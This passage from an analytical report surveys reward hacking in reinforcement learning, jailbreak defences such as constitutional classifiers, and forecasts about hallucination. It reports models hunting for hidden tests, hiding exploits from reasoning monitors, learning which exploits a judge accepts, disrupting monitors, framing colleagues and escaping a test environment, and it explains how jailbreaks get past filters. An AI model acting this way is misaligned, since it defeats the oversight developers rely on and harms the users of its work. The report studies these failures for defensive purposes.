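A repair may also come too late for a model that has already learned to look for loopholes. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models coding problems in an environment from which the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to search the whole file system for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers. This interpretation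 fits the Qwen experiment, in which the behaviour barely existed before training.

Developers can clean up training examples as well as graders, because the sample answers a model learns from before reinforcement learning may contain exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing these exploits kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. This needs only one pass through the data, provided someone can recognise the exploits.

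Clean-up can be a big job for a large developer. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after looking at its training data and the behaviour models were learning from it.

### Penalising exploits that a monitor catches

A developer who can't find every loophole can add a monitor, which checks each answer during training and flags those that look like exploits. The training program can then penalise a flagged answer by lowering its score, or screen it out by excluding it from the update. Most practical monitors are learned filters, such as a second language model or a probe on the activations of the model being trained, so they make mistakes.

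*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, compares penalties with inoculation prompting (telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed) on Qwen3-4B, in the coding task and a medical one. With the best methods, the model did about as well as one trained without any loophole and hacked no more often, within statistical noise. According to the paper, imperfect monitors and large differences between training runs make such results hard to rely on.

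*Steering RL Training* gives figures for the coding task, based on three training runs per method.

| Method | Answers that hacked after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 79% |
| Perfect monitor, with penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect monitor, with screening | 0.9% |
| Monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed at random | 15% |
| Probe with about 80% accuracy, with penalty | 0% |

The perfect monitor runs the real tests that the exploit avoids. A developer who could keep those tests out of the model's reach could use them as the grader, so this result shows the most a penalty could achieve.

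Screening did slightly worse because it removed only answers that failed the real tests. It kept answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests, so the model continued to practise replacing them, and some full exploits returned.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

The scoring rule gives a rough answer. Suppose the monitor is right with probability a, the penalty is 3 points, and an honest attempt solves the problem with probability s. If exploits always pass, the average scores are:

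exploit: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The last term is there because the monitor sometimes penalises honest work. With a at 90% and s at 35%, an exploit earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.25, as Wong and colleagues also calculate. In general, honesty pays better when:

a > 1 − s/2

A developer can use a less accurate monitor when the problems are easier for the model. If the model can solve 20% of the problems, the monitor must be right more than 90% of the time, but 75% is enough if the model can solve half.

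This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random, but real monitors tend to repeat the same mistakes, and reinforcement learning can find them. Wong and colleagues trained the model against a language-model judge and against a probe, with ten runs each, and most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate at the start, because the model had no pattern to exploit.

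In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned which exploits the judge would accept. Three other judges, not used in training, became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same answers. Adding a second judge at the end may therefore not catch this kind of evasion.

These results look much worse than the 0% for the probe in *Steering RL Training*. That probe had learned from examples of the same exploit, whereas the probe in the main later experiments had seen only other tasks, and the later runs were twice as long. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the exploit itself, it suppressed hacking, although in new runs the model's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. A penalty seems to work best against an exploit the developer already knows well, in which case the developer may be able to close the loophole instead.

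The size of the penalty also matters. Small, infrequent penalties failed to stop the hacking. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty that rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model gave only wrong answers that the probe did not flag.

Careful design can do much better. Wong and colleagues made the monitor quicker to flag answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. In the medical task, this cut the hacking rate by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the rate fell by 86 points, but by only 9 when the monitor was a probe. The researchers still advise developers not to treat a better monitor as a substitute for a well-designed task.

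### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning often reveals an exploit. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning during coding tasks. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring only the second model's actions and outputs.

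Penalising any reasoning that mentions an exploit may teach the model to stop mentioning exploits but keep using them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google ran into this problem by accident in one training run, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released. During training, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,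 so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of exploits also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent exploits would have increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by how often the model mentioned hacking would have thought the flaw was going away.

Google cites this run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it honest. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for their final output. When they penalised mentions of a certain form of cheating, the model also left those mentions out of its reasoning. These were early results in toy environments, but penalties on final outputs are very common in training.

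Penalties can therefore weaken containment. A company that plans to monitor an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating depends on the agent writing those signs down, and penalties may have taught the agent not to. Developers thus have a reason to keep at least one monitor out of training, even though the results with untrained judges suggest that this monitor would lose some accuracy too.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

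Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some exploits will happen in training and try to limit what the model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that only passes the given tests, and remove that instruction after training. They argue that a model that already cheats when told to doesn't have to change much to fit examples of cheating, so training is less likely to make it cheat when nobody asks.

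In four experiments, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skill the researchers wanted to teach. Instructions that brought out the most cheating before training also tended to protect best. However, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name, and the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests. All four experiments used supervised training, in which a model copies sample answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

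The method attracted more attention when Anthropic researchers applied it to a larger problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers first taught a model about several exploits, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those exploits worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. One exploit makes the program exit with a success code before any test can fail.

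Once the model had learned to hack, researchers gave it six tests of wider misbehaviour, including whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it and whether it would frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose even though the coding tasks had nothing to do with monitors or colleagues.

A likely explanation is that a model that keeps breaking rules in training becomes more like a rule-breaker in general. If the training prompt says that the exploit is acceptable, using it breaks no rule. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such a prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model kept exploiting the graders. When the prompt told the model not to hack, it learned the exploits later, but its wider misbehaviour increased.

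### An attempt to repeat the result

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Most of their models learned to hack, but this only sometimes led to wider misbehaviour.

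One of the most misaligned models, a version of Olmo 7B, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across the six tests. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 percentage points came from the test about framing a colleague, in which it misbehaved 65% of the time.

Reward hacking didn't cause all of the misbehaviour. Two models misbehaved more after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also became slightly more prone to misbehave in a control run where the exploits didn't work.

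Golechha and colleagues then trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from asking it to hack to asking it not to. The model learned to hack with all of them, and fastest when asked to. Inoculation prompts led to the most misbehaviour on the monitoring and colleague tests, the opposite of what MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. Each prompt was run only once, so this result could easily be chance. The replication gives some support to the idea that hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, but it doesn't support the claim that inoculation prevents this.

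Results also conflict on whether inoculation stops the hacking itself. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs, and it somewhat reduced coding performance. In *Countdown-Code*, it nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed, but penalties better preserved the model's performance on the real task.

### Two criticisms of inoculation

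One criticism is that the method may work partly by tying everything the model learns to the training prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on playful French answers, with an instruction asking for playfulness. They wanted the model to keep the French and lose the playfulness, but when the instruction was removed after training, it lost much of both. In some cases, an irrelevant sentence in the training prompts had a similar effect. Rewording the instruction thousands of ways restored most of the French, but in most other experiments of this kind, it also brought back more of the unwanted trait.

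If this criticism is right, some of the measured benefit comes from testing the model with a prompt unlike those used in training. The model would then lose useful skills along with the bad habit, and the habit might return whenever a user's prompt resembled the training instruction.

The other criticism is that complicated behaviour needs a detailed prompt. Many early experiments used crude exploits, such as code that returns the expected answer for each test. A later experiment used more realistic exploits, in which the code looked like a real solution but had the test answers hidden in a fallback. A short instruction to hack did little to prevent wider misbehaviour, but an instruction based on the long prompt that had generated the examples prevented it completely.

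A developer who knows that much about an exploit could probably write a monitor for it. Inoculation would be most valuable against exploits that nobody has noticed, and for those developers can only write a general instruction.

### Correction or containment?

Inoculation prompting resembles containment in that the developer lets the exploits continue during training and tries to limit the damage. But the limit exists only in the model's weights, and no code or permission setting stops an inoculated model from disrupting a monitor. The method is therefore better understood as correction aimed at the wider misbehaviour. A team should judge it like any other training method, by measuring how often that misbehaviour still occurs.

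Limiting what a model learns from exploits is meant to stop reward hacking from leading to other misconduct, such as framing a colleague. Most customers have a different problem. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the code, they get broken software whether or not the agent misbehaves in other ways.

### How often current models cheat

Testers often use impossible tasks to measure reward hacking. If a coding problem has no honest solution, a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results from spring 2026, compares two models on such tasks, with and without an instruction not to hack.

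| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row and responded better to the instruction not to hack. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-use tasks when given that instruction, so a company should test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

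Gray Swan began publishing a newer, independent comparison on 1 December. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and an agent can fail by tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One model did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

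InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. As with prompt injection, gaps this wide suggest that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

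A low score can also mean that a model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

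On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave them the same score. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers its solution used, and that it exploited a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark. These findings come from a couple of days' work and cover few tasks, but they are a reason to doubt that Fable 5.2 cheats as rarely in everyday use as on tests it can recognise.

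Reward hacking can also cause harm beyond a false score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems to look for information about the test. Developers have since tightened the isolation around such tests.

For a company that uses coding agents, containing reward hacking often blocks less useful work than containing prompt injection. With CaMeL, agents failed a large share of the tasks they could otherwise complete, but an agent that can't edit the final tests can still do nearly all of its legitimate work. In the storage example, letting the agent delete only its own team's files would have prevented the damage. Such limits are worth having even if the model cheats less than 1% of the time.

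Protecting the test files doesn't help when the tests themselves are incomplete. An agent can leave those files alone and still write code that passes every test without doing what the customer wanted. Someone then has to review the work or write better tests, and how often the model cheats determines how much of that checking the company can safely skip.

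## Jailbreaks: refusal training and the classifiers around it

A coding agent that games its tests leaves the customer with bad software, but a jailbreak can hurt people who have never used the model, because the person behind it may want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with explosives and attack planning.

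### What refusal training achieves

The usual correction for this flaw is refusal training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on sensitive but legitimate requests paired with helpful answers. The model should tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous, but refuse to tell someone who says they want to poison a relative.

Refusal training works well on ordinary requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without added safeguards, on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. About 97.1% of its responses gave no help with the harm, and it refused only 0.03% of legitimate requests on the same subjects. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a disinformation campaign one at a time, the model declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones already added up to. It could not have done this if the requests had come from separate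 accounts.

These tests used prepared requests and simulated users, but a determined attacker keeps searching for an input that works. Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge from the weights. Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that even if training makes a model much less likely to comply, an attacker may need only a slightly longer prompt. According to Davies, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tested by December 2025.

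Making the whole model more cautious also makes it refuse more legitimate requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5 runs with standing instructions to take more care on certain subjects. In testing, those instructions reduced the share of harmful requests it helped with from 3.1% to 1.5%, but raised the share of legitimate requests it refused from 0.01% to 0.49%.

A separate classifier lets a developer be strict about a few subjects, such as biological weapons, without making the model overcautious about everything else. The classifier only judges conversations, so its developer can train it for that task alone. Davies reports that such targeted work can make jailbreaking take much longer. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only ten minutes on other kinds of harm. In another comparison, one model took ten minutes to jailbreak, and a model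 released six months later took more than seven hours.

### A written list that becomes a filter

Anthropic's best-known classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's values. In one of the company's examples, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, a language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, both permitted and prohibited. It translates them into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the examples cover more than plainly worded questions. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, the company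 can add it to the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the guarded prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

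Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%. In February 2025, the company put a demonstration online with eight forbidden questions. Within about a week, four people had got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The low success rate of prepared attacks was again little help in predicting how long the system would last against people who could adapt.

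### Making the filter cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that adds about 1% to the computation and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would be about 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate. Testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

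Most of the saving in computation comes from checking in two stages. A probe reads activations the main model has already computed, which adds very little computation, and sends anything suspicious to a full classifier. Suppose the full classifier needs half as much computation as generating the answer. Running it on all traffic would add 50% to the computation, but if the probe sends it only 2% of traffic, it adds 1%.

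Two stages also reduce false alarms, because the second can clear what the first flagged by mistake. Suppose the probe flags 2% of harmless requests and the classifier clears 95% of those. The system then blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests. The drawback is that a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 97% of those. The system then catches about 96%. A developer would set the probe to flag too much rather than too little, because the classifier can clear false alarms but never sees the requests the probe misses.

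### One model released in two forms

Anthropic used this two-stage design for Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It trained the cybersecurity classifiers on examples of misuse and on attacks from its own automated attackers, with extra weight on long, multi-step agent tasks.

The company had reason to worry about the underlying model. In one test without safeguards, the model wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In a biology exercise, pairs of people using the model took 16 hours to design strategies to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that this work would otherwise take an average of 72.5 working days. The same ability could help someone trying to cause such a disease.

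Anthropic released this model to the public as Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged security questions usually go to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's API blocks flagged requests by default, but companies that build on it can choose to have a weaker model answer them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software.

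Handing a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 limits the damage from misuse to roughly what Opus 4.8 could do, as long as the classifiers flag the request early enough. They flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark on exploiting browser flaws, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 may have done some of the work before the handover.

Anthropic had several groups try to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch. Some of them attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

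| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simpler task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks |
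| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The bounty results are less reassuring than they look because participants had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. The UK institute's results were interim, and the institute warned against comparing them with its tests of other models.

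### How quickly a developer repairs a break

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, and the speed of that update matters as much as the strength of the classifiers.

Suppose attackers need D days to find a new universal jailbreak, and the developer takes F days to notice and block it. If the attackers start again after each fix, they have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

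F / (D + F)

If D is five days and F is one day, the share is about 17%. If the fix takes 30 days, the share is 86%. Doubling the time attackers need to ten days would then only lower it to 75%, so a developer who is slow to fix flaws gains little from a somewhat stronger filter.

This calculation fits cyberattacks better than weapons. An attacker who relies on a model to break into a network needs its help throughout the attack, and fixing the jailbreak cuts off that help. Instructions for a weapon remain usable after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them.

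Fast repair also depends on someone reporting the jailbreak to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks require broad confidentiality agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

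### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on both versions of the model. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using the models (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

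Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to the model. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

Anthropic explains this with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. By this account, the Amazon researchers got answers only to requests within that margin. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, although outsiders could repeat the comparison with models that were already public. A government might also reasonably worry that a safeguard that failed slightly within days could soon fail more seriously.

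Neither side had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. Its success rate would not show that, because success rates count harmless and dangerous breaks equally.

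The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

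The 99% figure is for one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against the next one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension left companies that had built products on Fable 5 without the model for almost three weeks because of something other people had done with it. No test of over-refusal would have measured that harm. A company that depends on a model with dangerous abilities needs a fallback of its own.

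### What it costs to break different models

In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them. It split known jailbreaks into basic components, built a tool that recombines them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

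An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 across every domain cost about $58 to develop, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the strongest models would cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest.

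General capability explained little of the variation in earlier contests, and FAR.AI likewise attributes the gap to investment. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, which is good evidence that the developers of Grok and Gemini could have done much better in July. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, so it has working relationships with some of the companies it ranks.

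The $14,000 figure estimates the cost of a search with one tool built from existing techniques, not the price of breaking the two stronger models. FAR.AI says that skilled people can find many more jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

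These findings are compatible, because a model can resist a cheap automated search and still fail against experts who invent something new. If OpenAI fixed each jailbreak before the next round, the UK results also suggest that there were still others to find. A criminal group or a government could afford even $14,000. The greater obstacle may be that sending hundreds of thousands of suspicious prompts gives the developer many chances to notice the attackers and close their accounts.

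Attackers can also switch models. If Fable 5 blocks a request, they can try Grok, so for harms that either model could assist, strong filters on one may only move the misuse to the other.

### What biologists and security staff lose

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

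Biology is hard to filter because helpful and harmful work often look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can describe dangerous work as ordinary research, and a classifier that has only the conversation to go on can't check who is asking.

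In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

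Security staff had a similar problem, since they look for the same vulnerabilities that attackers do. With the next version, Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to help find vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. Fable 5.1 still hands over requests to write exploits or test a network by attacking it.

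A fall in blocked requests can therefore come from a more accurate classifier, which blocks fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through, or from a more permissive rule, which means the developer has accepted some risk that it previously refused. Neither percentage shows how many harmful requests now get through, so a reader can't tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement came without added risk.

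Anthropic checks the identity of professionals who need looser safeguards, and approval for Mythos loosens them only in the applicant's own field. This check can distinguish a hospital laboratory from a terrorist when both send identical questions, which no classifier can do. It also makes access depend on an application. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, so a vaccine researcher elsewhere had to use a weaker model.

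Some business customers also objected to Anthropic holding their data. Anthropic initially kept the traffic of models at this level for 30 days to find misuse spread over many requests. It has since developed a system that lets customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure.

### Models that anyone can download

All these filters run on the developer's side, between the user and the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers and leave the filters out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can remove it. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards against attackers who can change the weights directly. According to the published summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

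A company can use classifiers to block misuse of an open-weight model in its own product, but they don't restrict someone who downloads the model separately. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to make the model itself safe, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. That protection may not last, since a user can give the model the missing material or train it on that material.

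Downloadable models also limit what a filter on a closed model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights, was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so blocking Fable 5 from finding them kept little from a capable attacker. A filter is most useful for abilities that no downloadable model has yet, and it becomes less useful as downloadable models catch up.

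Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the classifiers, just as if the weights had been published, so containment also depends on the developer's computer security. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### Holding models back

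In November 2026, Amodei disclosed a pause in Anthropic's releases of new frontier models. The pause delayed some launches while the company improved its misuse classifiers, according to a passage from his essay that Johnson quotes. The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both decisions are separate from the delay in training its next model, which ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers.

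In June, Anthropic dealt with imprecise classifiers by blocking almost all biology requests and releasing Fable 5, but in November it withheld the models. A filter that was good enough for one model may not be for the next, even if it misses the same share of harmful requests. If a new model can do ten times as much damage with each request that gets through, the filter has to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same.

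The pause gives Anthropic time to improve its filters without exposing the public to the new models. It also withholds those models from the great majority of users, who would never misuse them. Other developers' models remain available, so the pause prevents misuse only to the extent that the withheld models would help an attacker more than models already available.

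## How earlier verdicts compare with later results

Anthropic's pause makes sense only if its filters can improve soon. Developers and their critics have made forecasts about these flaws since 2022, and many are now old enough to check.

### Forecasts that fabrication would soon end

In June 2023, a professor in Delhi asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinations. Altman expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and said that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*). That puts his deadline between December 2024 and June 2025.

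The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against him. According to Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. In April 2024, Raza Habib, who runs the startup Humanloop, told a conference that the problem would be solved "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

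Altman and Habib were too optimistic about the date. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (June 2025) reported that invented answers were still embarrassing users and holding back adoption. In November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on Artificial Analysis's test. Google's models improved most clearly in 2026, when they began to decline many more of the questions they couldn't answer. For short factual questions, models therefore reached Altman's "much better place" about a year late, and people still talk about the problem.

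Suleyman's forecast is harder to score because he didn't specify what the 20% is a percentage of. Fable 5.2 meets the standard if errors are counted as a share of all Artificial Analysis's questions, since it gets about 12% wrong. It fails if they are counted as a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly, since it gave wrong answers to 57% of those. Some 2023 models would probably also have passed on an easy enough set of questions.

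Habib's reasoning has held up better than the date he gave. He argued that base models already estimate well how likely they are to be right, and that training on human preferences makes those estimates worse. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed the same pattern. He also said that models could be useful even if they still fabricated, because people can design products that tolerate errors. Mathematicians now take this approach when they check a model's proofs in Lean.

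### Claims that fabrication is inherent

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She attributed the problem to a "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". She accepted that developers could tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be obscure and harder for readers to notice. Legal research tools have matched her prediction, since a misdescribed real case is harder to spot than an invented one. A lower fabrication rate is also consistent with what she predicted.

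Her explanation is harder to reconcile with later results. She said that language models only make things up, so their correct statements are correct "by chance". But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about half as many wrong answers as its predecessor and almost as many right ones, so something in the model must have distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

In the same article, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the more modest claim that there would be "some rate" at which a model predicts the next word inaccurately. No later result has contradicted her, but her claim would be hard to disprove because she didn't name a rate.

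In September 2023, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would still hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and that GPT-6 would too (GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023)). Both models still hallucinate. GPT-5 got about 31% of questions wrong in one test, and no model on Artificial Analysis's September 2026 board, which GPT-6 Astra led, had a hallucination rate below 1%. However, GPT-5 also declined questions far more often than OpenAI's earlier o3, so it wasn't just the bigger version Marcus described, and the result doesn't test his reasoning.

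### Simon Willison on prompt injection

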